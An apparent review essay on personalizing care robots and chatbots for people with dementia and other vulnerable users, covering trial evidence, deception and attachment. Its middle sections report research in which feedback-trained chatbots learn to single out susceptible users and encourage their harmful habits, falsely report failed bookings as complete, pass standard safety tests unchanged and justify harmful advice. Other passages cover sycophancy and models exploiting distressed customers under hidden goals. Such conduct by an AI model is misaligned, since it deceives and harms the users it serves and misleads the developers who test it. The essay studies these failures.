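Suppose a robot plays a question game with a woman who has dementia, and makes the game easier when the running average of her scores falls below 50 percent. For months she has scored 90 percent. Then an infection leaves her much more confused, and she scores only 20 percent at the same level of difficulty. The average falls to 83 percent after one session, 61 after five and 50.1 after eight. The robot therefore makes the game easier only after the ninth session, when she has been getting four in five questions wrong for three weeks.

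If the robot learned faster, moving the average halfway toward each new score, the average would drop to 55 percent after one session and 37.5 percent after two, and the robot would switch to an easier game within a week. But suppose she hasn't declined and just has one bad evening, when she gets nothing right. The slow average would fall to 81 percent and the game would stay the same, while the fast average would fall to 45 percent and the robot would give her a game that is too easy the next morning. No single learning rate handles both sudden decline and sundowning well, because the robot needs to learn quickly from the first and slowly from the second.

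A better design might offer an easier game as soon as she struggles, without changing the long-term estimate. It might also alert a caregiver if the low scores continue for several sessions. The caregiver may know about the infection, which the robot cannot infer from game scores.

A cap on total change in behavior from a fixed starting point would protect a child from a tutor that drifts, but it would eventually harm a person with dementia, because a robot that suits the late stage of the disease has to behave very differently from how it did at first. Someone would need to move the starting point as the disease progresses, and who may do that depends partly on consent and on caregivers' authority.

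### Failing to adapt and adapting wrongly

Kubota and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a robot does not adapt when it should, from errors of commission, in which it adapts in the wrong way. A robot that keeps giving spoken reminders to someone who no longer understands them makes an error of omission. It makes an error of commission if it treats one confused evening as a permanent decline and asks only yes-or-no questions the next morning, when the person is lucid. Either error can damage a person's confidence in their own mind and lead them to stop using the robot.

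Stricter limits on adaptation make a robot less likely to adapt wrongly but more likely to miss a change in its owner's needs. A sensible limit therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm. Waiting a week to change the music does little damage, but waiting a week to notice that someone can no longer follow instructions about her medication could be dangerous.

Kubota and colleagues cite facial analysis software that was fairly accurate for older adults without dementia but significantly less accurate for those with it. A system that uses such software to detect agitation may miss it until the person is already distressed, or raise so many false alarms that caregivers stop responding.

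Some frustration is unavoidable even with a skilled human caregiver, so a rule that allowed none would also rule out human care. Kubota and colleagues propose that a robot should try to prevent frustration, respond when it happens, and cause no more of it than a person would. The comparison with a person is a useful standard because researchers can measure frustration with both robots and human caregivers.

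### Four risks, and the two that accuracy can increase

Kubota and colleagues identify four main risks of personalizing robots for people with dementia. They draw on earlier research and their own work with caregivers, but do not estimate how often each harm occurs.

| Risk | Example | Likely effect of more accurate personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe errors | Self-care advice that ignores another illness | Fewer errors |
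| Loss of autonomy | A robot refuses food that its owner wants | Better help, but also more effective steering |
| Isolation | A person prefers the robot to her visitors | Can increase |
| Manipulative design | A robot persuades its owner to buy a sponsor's product | Can increase |

One caregiver told the researchers about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who felt ill and wanted only popsicles, sometimes more than ten a day. The popsicles gave her joy but upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar. Caregivers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her requests. It could also explain the problem or change the subject. A personalized robot would be especially good at changing the subject because it would know which topics and treats she likes. She would be healthier and probably calmer, but she might never realize the robot had overruled her.

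Giving a person with dementia complete control over a robot can also be dangerous. A robot that needs her permission to act cannot intervene when she climbs on an unsteady chair to reach a cupboard. Kubota and colleagues expect that people will want robots to put safety ahead of autonomy, as they often want human caregivers to do, but they consider the right balance an open question.

Both poor and very good personalization can isolate a person with dementia. A robot that misjudges her abilities can make her doubt that she can hold a conversation, and she may withdraw from friends. She may also find a robot that has learned exactly what she likes easier to be with than her family, who get tired and disagree with her. Caregivers who trust a well-personalized robot may leave her alone with it for longer.

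Manipulative design, often called dark patterns, means designing a product to get people to act against their interests. Kubota and colleagues imagine a robot that recommends a sponsor's meal kit and asks for a credit card number. A robot that could detect when its owner was most receptive to touch and eye contact could use them to strengthen her bond with it. Its developer could also make it hard to switch off. The better the robot could detect when she was lonely, the better it could time a suggestion to call her sister or an attempt to sell her something. Tests showing that the robot assesses her accurately would therefore not rule out manipulation.

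People often cannot choose how much a robot learns about them. In *Balancing personalization and privacy* (Mannheim, Edan and colleagues, 2026), 18 developers and researchers identified 41 types of data that robots for older people use. Older users had little control over any of this data and in effect had to accept or refuse the whole robot. The interviews were not specifically about dementia, but someone with dementia who wants medication reminders without a record of her moods would face the same choice.

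### The PARO trial

The best-studied robot in dementia care is PARO, which looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn. It moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and makes seal noises in response to touch and sound. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested it with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. They randomized whole facilities so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seal.

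Residents of nine facilities received PARO, a robotic seal, for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. Residents of ten others received the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and residents of the remaining nine had their usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal and left, so that a helper's company would not affect the results. Sessions took place between 1 and 5 p.m., when agitation is usually highest. The main measurements came from video recordings.

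| Outcome after ten weeks | PARO compared with the switched-off seal | PARO compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (d = 0.61) | No comparison possible |
| Talking | More (d = 0.29) | No comparison possible |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | Slightly more (d = 0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No significant difference | Slightly less (d = 0.12) |
| Agitation rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

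The moving PARO seal held people's attention better, but it did not clearly improve their mood or reduce their agitation more than a soft toy did. The DREAM clinic trial found something similar in autistic children, who were more engaged with a robot but learned no more. Some of PARO's appeal was novelty. In the first week it gave people more pleasure than the switched-off seal (d = 0.59), but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. Five weeks after the sessions ended, there was little sign of lasting benefit.

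Observers also recorded more anger in the PARO group than under usual care in the first and fifth weeks. In the videos, a few people seemed to account for it. Some were angry because the seal had interrupted them, and others because somebody had taken it away. Moyle and colleagues consider the anger a possible adverse effect. The staff ratings of agitation are less reliable than the videos because many staff did not complete the forms.

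PARO reacts to people but keeps no model of them, according to Valentine and colleagues, so the trial does not show whether adaptation helps.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Socially assistive robots for people with dementia* (Yu, Sommerlad and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 66 studies and found no clear benefit for cognition, quality of life or neuropsychiatric symptoms such as agitation, apathy and anxiety. Its pooled results exclude the largest trial, by Moyle and colleagues, because the reviewers could not obtain the data they needed. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did find less agitation and anxiety across 15 reports of randomized trials, but no significant effect on cognition, depression or quality of life.

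The two reviews' estimates for agitation are closer than their conclusions suggest. Yu and colleagues estimated that PARO reduced agitation by about 0.25 standard deviations immediately after treatment, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of 0.57 to an increase of 0.06. Fan and colleagues estimated a reduction of 0.36, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.56. Both estimates are consistent with a small benefit, but both reviews compare robots with usual care, so some of the benefit may come from having something soft to hold. The anxiety result is based on only two studies, with 102 participants.

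The latest meta-analysis, *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, pools trials in older adults with trials in children and other patients, so its results do not isolate the effect on people with dementia. It found no significant effect on agitation, cognition or quality of life. Neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, but the improvement was no longer significant in five of six reanalyses that each left out one trial. The paper concludes that the evidence does not support routine use of care robots.

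*Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* combined 20 randomized trials and found a small overall benefit of 0.286 standard deviations, and a similar one for maintenance. But that figure averages neuropsychiatric and social outcomes, so it could be positive even if robots had no effect on some of them. The evidence for a cognitive benefit is weaker. Fan and colleagues estimated an effect on cognition of 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.26, which makes a large average benefit unlikely.

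The benefits of robots may be clearer for caregivers than for the people they care for. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared sessions held once and three times a week among 85 people in group homes. After a month, caregivers in the three-times-a-week group reported a lower burden, but the difference in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. Easing caregivers' burden is valuable, but it does not necessarily make residents happier.

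Averages also hide differences between people. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which those with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more from the robot PARO. Kubota and colleagues cite research linking PARO with irritability and hallucinations in people with severe dementia. A robot that helps someone now may therefore upset them as their dementia progresses, and the right adaptation may be to stop using it.

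### How few trials test personalization

Valentine and colleagues found no published example of a robot that could detect progressive cognitive decline, update its model of the person and change its behavior in later sessions. Of the 19 studies in their table, only two describe systems that update their information about a user between sessions. One system, tested in a six-month pilot, adjusted a robot's personality and the difficulty of its tasks. The other, a humanoid robot called Nadine, remembered conversations across 29 sessions. They also cite a meta-analysis of 14 randomized trials in long-term care facilities in which no trial used personalization.

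The closest favorable evidence comes from software without a robot. Valentine and colleagues cite a study of people with mild cognitive impairment in which training personalized by machine learning worked better than generic training. In another project, sensors in more than 250 homes detected decline one to two years before doctors diagnosed it. Researchers have not yet combined this kind of detection with a robot that adapts.

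Testing such a robot would be difficult, because its users will probably get worse even if it works. If a woman's memory score falls by two points in a year, the robot may have failed, or it may have prevented a four-point fall. Researchers would need a comparison group to tell which, and the trial would have to last long enough for people to decline; the PARO trial lasted ten weeks. Valentine and colleagues suggest also measuring how well the robot's choices match clinicians' recommendations and how much autonomy people keep.

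### Whether a robot may deceive someone with dementia

Some people with dementia will believe that a robot is alive or a person, whatever its designers intended. Caregivers have suggested encouraging such beliefs. A robot with a caregiver's face or voice might persuade someone to go back to bed, eat or take medication. Kubota and colleagues report that people with dementia trust robots more when they resemble someone familiar.

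People who defend such deception can point out that caregivers already deceive people out of kindness. One professional caregiver told the researchers about a former accountant who believed she was the care organization's accountant. The caregiver let her believe it out of respect for her expertise. Telling the truth can also be cruel, because a woman who asks where her husband is and learns that he is dead may grieve as if he had just died, forget the answer, and ask again the next evening. Some scholars accept deception if it is in the person's best interest, and many argue that people take real comfort from a robot even if it only simulates sympathy.

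Critics call this kind of deception a "moral failure" because it may leave the person believing in a different reality from everyone around her. She also can't object to a deception she doesn't know about. The people who decide what is best for her may benefit from the deception themselves, since a false belief that keeps her calm also makes their work easier.

Letting a woman with dementia believe that a robotic seal is alive seems easier to defend than letting her believe that a robot is her daughter. The first belief may do her little harm, and nobody has to tell her anything false to sustain it. A robot with her daughter's voice influences her through her trust in a real person, and whoever controls the robot can use that trust too, including a company that wants her credit card number. The evidence that a more lifelike robot provides more comfort is also weak. After ten weeks, PARO gave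 people no significantly greater pleasure than the switched-off seal, although the trial did not measure what they believed about either.

A robot that learns from rewards might start telling white lies without anyone deciding that it should. If it gets a reward whenever its owner takes her pills, it might learn that saying "your daughter is coming at six" gets her to take them every evening. A nurse who tells a white lie chooses it for that occasion and can decide not to repeat it. Someone who accepts compassionate lies from caregivers could therefore still reasonably forbid a robot to discover them by trial and error. Designers could keep such statements out of the learning process, as Kiwi's designers did with its story about needing help to get home.

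## What a system learns when it is rewarded for approval or use

A chatbot that learns from its users' approval can find ways to earn its reward that nobody planned, just as a robot might learn to tell its owner white lies because they get her to take her pills. If a few people rate false reassurance highly, training can teach the chatbot to reassure those people falsely and stay honest with everyone else. This can happen without the company intending it, and the company may not notice.

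### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drinking. In another, they asked for help booking a flight or hotel, but the booking tool kept failing and they could not see the error. In others, they asked whether to try something risky for the first time, or asked political questions.

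Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. A 60 percent chance of an 8 and a 40 percent chance of a 6, for example, gave a reward of 7.2. In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations per setting. They counted the ten with the highest rewards as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down, then adjusted the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

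Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds when every user rewarded it. The therapy chatbot encouraged people to drink, gamble or steal if that was what they wanted to hear. When one simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot called the plan clever. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The advice chatbot left out the risks of whatever the user was considering, and the political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views.

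The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that only 2 percent would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Background notes described the 2 percent as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful habits of the 2 percent while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

A note that calls someone gullible is an unusually easy clue, so the researchers tried others, this time with half the users vulnerable. When the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the rest liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. When the notes were identical and the chatbot could use only the conversation to tell users apart, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with the others. A system could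 therefore single out people with dementia without knowing their diagnosis, by picking up on any habit associated with susceptibility, such as asking the same question twice.

### Why 2 percent of users is enough

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70 percent of a chatbot's honest replies. Manipulative replies annoy most users, who give a thumbs-up to only 20 percent of them, but the 2 percent of users who are susceptible give a thumbs-up to 95 percent.

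| Strategy | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest with everyone | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Manipulate everyone | 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.95 | 0.215 |
| Manipulate only the susceptible 2 percent | 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.95 | 0.705 |

A system that cannot tell its users apart will settle on honesty, because manipulating everyone scores badly. If it can tell them apart, it learns the highest-scoring reply for each kind of user separately. For susceptible users, that reply is manipulative, since manipulation scores 0.95 and honesty 0.70. The rarity of these users affects how long the system takes to learn this, but not which strategy scores higher.

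The average rating hardly moves. A company would need roughly 130,000 ratings of each version to reliably detect a rise from 0.700 to 0.705. If it did, it would see an improvement and probably release the new version. Breaking the ratings down by group would not help much, because the people the chatbot manipulates would appear to be its most satisfied users. To detect the manipulation, someone has to read the conversations or measure something other than approval.

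Targeting is harder when the system is unsure who is susceptible. With these scores, manipulating a user raises the expected score only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above two-thirds. Only one user in fifty is susceptible, so to reach that threshold, a clue would have to be about 98 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A single message will rarely provide evidence that strong, but months of stored memories might.

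In at least one commercial system, an average concealed a group that was doing worse, though there was no sign of manipulation. Pinterest tried rewarding recommendations that led to longer sessions, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). Weekly users rose by 0.1 percent, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention trending downward among people outside its core users.

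### Remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75 percent of the data, the harmful behavior in the therapy setting fell only a little.

They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the chatbot still learned to encourage bad habits from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, it stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would eventually discover a missing reservation, but might never realize that the chatbot had talked her out of a trip to avoid a bad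 rating.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, because the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model. The added safety examples improved test scores without removing the harm, so a developer relying on the scores would have had more confidence in a chatbot that was still dangerous. Having the chatbot write out its reasoning first was not a safeguard either, because it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

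The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptibility into them. They acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic, such as risky choices that reliably turned out well. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but does not estimate how many there are. None of the simulated users specifically represented a child, an autistic person or someone with dementia. Still, it seems likely that at least a few people in a large population would reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

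### What later experiments changed

The main follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), reports more mixed results. The researchers trained 11 small models in three of the same settings, with vulnerable users making up half the population. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

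To find out why, the researchers made the advice setting gradually more like the therapy one. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to break the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to that of the therapy setting only after they also removed differences in writing style, such as how much a user seemed to want approval. Larger models seem to be more careful when their instructions state that a user is vulnerable, but also better at picking up and exploiting hints. A note that a user has dementia could therefore make a chatbot gentler or help it exploit that user, depending on its training.

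This study is more encouraging about safety training than the earlier one. Two models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained chatbots the same size as those two showed little or no exploitation. The training method may explain part of the difference between the studies. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply could have a large effect if it earned a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, and a model that almost never produces a harmful reply has little chance to learn from one. Eshuijs and colleagues also did not test a 2 percent minority, and their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, is far smaller than today's leading ones.

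Models can also exploit vulnerable people because someone tells them to sell something. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers toward whichever of two options the model would not otherwise have recommended. One customer, who said money was extremely tight, asked an airline's chatbot whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The chatbot cited her tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

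Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way. Among the nine open models, the rate was 10.4 percentage points higher for customers who mentioned financial strain than for those who said money was no issue, and distress raised it by 6.7 points. Customers who said they did not understand the subject fared slightly better than those who said they did. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the hidden instruction, so the behavior is avoidable. But the other models already have the skill, and a reward for approval or sales would only need to reinforce its use.

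User ratings would be a poor way to catch this kind of manipulation. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot with a hidden goal made people's odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times higher, yet those people still rated the chatbot as helpful.

### Sycophancy, and whether memory makes it worse

Sycophancy is a milder and much more common result of the same kind of training. Companies usually refine a model by asking people which of two replies is better and rewarding the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People often prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the model learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after this training.

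*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two replies cannot record why someone preferred one. That may be true of preference data alone, but companies can combine it with other rewards. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its 2025 update was sycophantic because a new thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward had weakened a primary reward "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI also used thumbs ratings as one measure when it tested new models on a small number of users. A test that relies on the same ratings as the training is unlikely to reveal a problem with those ratings.

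A Stanford study found that chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people did, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 1119* (2026). After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more certain they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, so a company that rewards its chatbot for being used will tend to reward sycophancy too.

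Memory often makes this worse, though not in every model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave several models either the students' conversations or a short profile drawn from them. The models generated advice on personal disputes, and the researchers checked it for any statement that the user was in the wrong.

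| Model | Change in sycophancy with a memory profile |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change |

Llama 4 Scout became 25 percent more sycophantic when given the full conversations and 15 percent more sycophantic when given invented conversations unrelated to the user, so some of the effect must come from the presence of a long conversation, whoever it is about. GPT 5.1's sycophancy did not change significantly with either the profile or the conversations, which suggests that a chatbot can remember people without flattering them more.

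The way a system stores memories can also affect sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with three memory systems than when the model was simply given its old chats. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to store. The paper proposes keeping the chatbot's side of the conversation as well as the user's, or storing a summary of the whole conversation. This could plausibly help because a note saying "believes her sister is stealing from her" leaves out the chatbot's reply that the missing purse might be in the laundry. Together with the larger increase that Wang and colleagues measured across 13 models, these results indicate that memory is a risk factor for sycophancy, but there are no comparable measurements with children or people with dementia.

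### When a system can change what a person wants

Even an honest rating can mislead if the system has changed the person who gives it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more.

A recommender that counts clicks scores each action by what the person wants at that moment:

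total reward = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

Here a is the system's action at each step, and θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The first conspiracy video scores −100, because Bob does not want it. Each later one scores +100, because by then he wants them. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, and he will be satisfied with the result.

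*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, says that user feedback reflects users' real preferences and so makes the reward harder to game. In a live test, training on this feedback raised watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for training on a learned estimate of what users like. Bob's clicks also reflect his real preferences, but the recommender gave him those preferences.

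Planning less far ahead does not reliably help. A system that considered only the next step would leave Bob alone, but it might show clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgment should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment scores the system | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
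| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | May leave the system with little to do |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait |
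| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version, each of which must prefer the system to having none | Often permits only inaction |

Children and people with dementia make the choice especially hard. A tutor is supposed to change a child, so judging the tutor by what she liked at six would defeat its purpose. Without the robot, a man with dementia might have become frightened and confused, and what he would want in that state is a poor guide to what he should have. If a lifelong vegetarian with dementia asks for ham, her earlier and present wishes conflict even though no machine has influenced either.

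Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another without settling such questions, and they hope machines can too. In practice, a user's satisfaction should count for less when the system may have produced it.

### Four things a designer could reward

| Reward | Advantage | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time used | Immediate and almost free | Make stopping harder, or end every reply with a question |
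| Ratings | Reflect the user's own opinion | Flatter, hide mistakes, encourage bad ideas |
| Task progress | Closer to the purpose of the system | Choose easy tasks, or give away answers |
| A teacher's or clinician's judgment | Can include effects the user does not notice | Coach for the assessment, or keep the person quiet and compliant |

Time spent using a system is the easiest reward to collect and the least connected to whether someone is better off. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the stated goal. In week-long tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, one of them by 19.4 percent on a measure of depth. With another version, the model that predicted engagement rated the replies very highly, but actual engagement fell. Meta now treats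 suspiciously high predictions as a warning, which stops the system from raising its predicted engagement without raising actual engagement. This check does not protect someone who chats more than is good for them, and week-long tests are too short to detect reliance that grows over a month.

Ratings from paid reviewers are safer to train on than ratings from users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid reviewer who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most reviewers share. When users rate the replies themselves, the model can use what they write to work out how to get a good rating from them.

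Task progress is a better reward for a tutor than approval or use, because a child who can do more sums has benefited. But designers have to define progress. If every correct answer earns a point, a tutor can collect points by asking only easy questions. Kiwi's designers avoided this by rewarding harder levels. In dementia care, a person's score may fall because of the disease, so a robot could lose reward while doing everything right.

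A teacher or clinician can notice that a girl has stopped talking to her friends, or that a man is calmer only because he has given up asking for things. But these judgments come late. If a therapist gives one score a month and the robot makes 50 replies in each of 30 sessions, 1,500 replies share one score, and the robot has little way to tell which ones helped. The person giving the score may also have an interest in the result. A tired nurse could easily give high marks to a robot that keeps patients from calling for help.

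Designers could address this by combining rewards, but Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, warn that some requirements should not be traded off. A false answer should not become acceptable because it is reassuring. In the earlier example, suppose the designers add honesty to the score, worth 1 for an honest reply and 0 for a manipulative one. With susceptible users, manipulation still scores higher unless honesty makes up more than a fifth of the total. A fixed rule against false statements avoids this trade-off, but only if a filter can recognize the forbidden behavior. In the booking experiment, the filter caught the lies but missed the hints about the weather.

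## Attachment and dependence, and what adaptation adds to them

Rewarding a system for use or approval favors behavior that brings people back, including behavior that inspires affection. Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to a system and is upset to lose it. It is not harmful in itself, unlike dependence, which is reliance that the person finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of life.

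Attachment to a machine is different from dependence on it. A girl who cries when her robot tutor goes away for repair, but is playing outside with her brother an hour later, is attached to it. A boy is dependent on a chatbot if he chats with it until three in the morning, falls asleep in class and has twice tried and failed to stop, even if he isn't fond of it.

### How researchers measure attachment and dependence

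Most studies use questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used four questionnaires in a trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

| Scale | What it measures | Range | Average early in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated, whatever the person's actual contact with others | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Socialization | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
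| Emotional dependence | Distress at separation from the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Compulsive use that harms health or social life | 1 to 5 | 1.20 |

The name "emotional dependence" is a little misleading for a measure of distress at separation, which is mostly a sign of attachment. The problematic use scale comes closer to measuring dependence. Headlines about chatbots making people emotionally dependent may therefore describe people who only missed a chatbot.

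These scales may not work for children, autistic people or people with dementia. Fang and colleagues gave them to adults with an average age of 40 and did not test whether they work for these groups. A six-year-old would need someone to read the questions aloud, and might give whatever answer seemed to please that person. A man with moderate dementia may not remember how he felt last week. Autistic people are more likely than others to have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. Fang and colleagues list alexithymia among the traits that went with low loneliness and plenty of contact with people, but the people who had it may have been either less lonely or less able to tell that they were lonely.

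When people cannot fill in a questionnaire, a parent or nurse can watch them for signs of attachment and dependence. Signs of attachment include going to the robot when upset, calming down once it is there, and protesting when it leaves. Psychologists have long assessed infants' bonds with their parents in a similar way, by having the parent leave the room and come back, but that does not make the method valid for bonds with robots. Signs of dependence include lost sleep, abandoned hobbies, secrecy and failed attempts to cut down.

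Observers can misread these signs. A woman with dementia who asks for her robotic seal ten times in an hour may not remember having asked before. An autistic boy who talks about a robot all day may simply be as interested in it as another child is in trains.

Automated classifiers can also search conversations for signs of attachment. Fang and colleagues used them to find messages in which people sought support or seemed distressed that the chatbot was unavailable. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found that emotional dependence coincided with harm in the relationship 25 times, the third-highest count it recorded. Such counts cannot show whether the dependence or the harm came first.

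### A four-week trial with 981 adults

Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of topic. Participants either typed, talked with a ChatGPT voice that was neutral and professional, or talked with one that was more expressive and emotionally engaging. They discussed either a topic of their choice, a personal question such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one such as how history had shaped technology.

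On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year, rather than the chatbot, could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Most people did little more than the study required, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, though the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

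This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because people chose how long to chat. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's early scores, which accounts for people who were already lonely but not for everything that happened to them during the month. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, and he feels lonelier and starts talking to the chatbot for twenty minutes a night. His results would look the same as if the chatbot had made him lonely. To find out whether longer use causes the harm, researchers would have to assign chat time at random.

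The researchers did assign the voices at random. At equal amounts of use, people who spoke with the chatbot scored lower on emotional dependence than people who typed, and those who heard the engaging voice scored lowest. The differences were only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but they count against the common assumption that a more humanlike chatbot must be more addictive.

Comparing people at equal amounts of use undoes some of the randomization, however, because the engaging voice also led people to spend more time, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Someone who chats for only five minutes despite an engaging voice may differ from someone who types for five minutes. The advantages of voice also faded with longer daily use, and the neutral voice was then associated with less socializing and more problematic use than text.

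The topics also had unexpected effects. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent. Among heavy users, those given impersonal topics were more emotionally dependent. Fang and colleagues suggest that these people may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and lost confidence in making their own. If so, rules limited to romantic or companion chatbots would not cover a teenager who asks a homework assistant to decide everything for her.

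### Longer studies and younger users

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, twice about a year apart. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower well-being. Two surveys are more informative than one, but only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, which works only if their assumptions about who dropped out are right. Another possible explanation for the result is that people who were losing touch with friends for other reasons turned to AI. Of the 439 who answered both surveys, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots altogether, which suggests that many users can give them up.

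*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a randomized trial that complicates the idea that companions are inherently addictive. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Habit differs from attachment, since someone can do a crossword every morning and not miss it on vacation. But the result is a good reason not to treat daily use as proof of dependence.

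The evidence on minors is weaker. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style, which talk like a friend, appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, but preferring a style does not show dependence on it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and linked attachment to role-play, memory, and harm to their social and academic lives. However, people who post about relying too much on a chatbot are not typical users, and satisfied users have less reason to post.

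Studies of autistic users are even harder to find. The trials of robots for autistic children mostly measured skills and attention, and a child's engagement in twelve therapy sessions is weak evidence of how he would feel about a companion he always had with him.

### Children's bonds with robots, and the closure of Moxie's maker

Young children can quickly become fond of robots, as they did with the AI toy Gabbo. It is less clear what happens to children when such a relationship ends.

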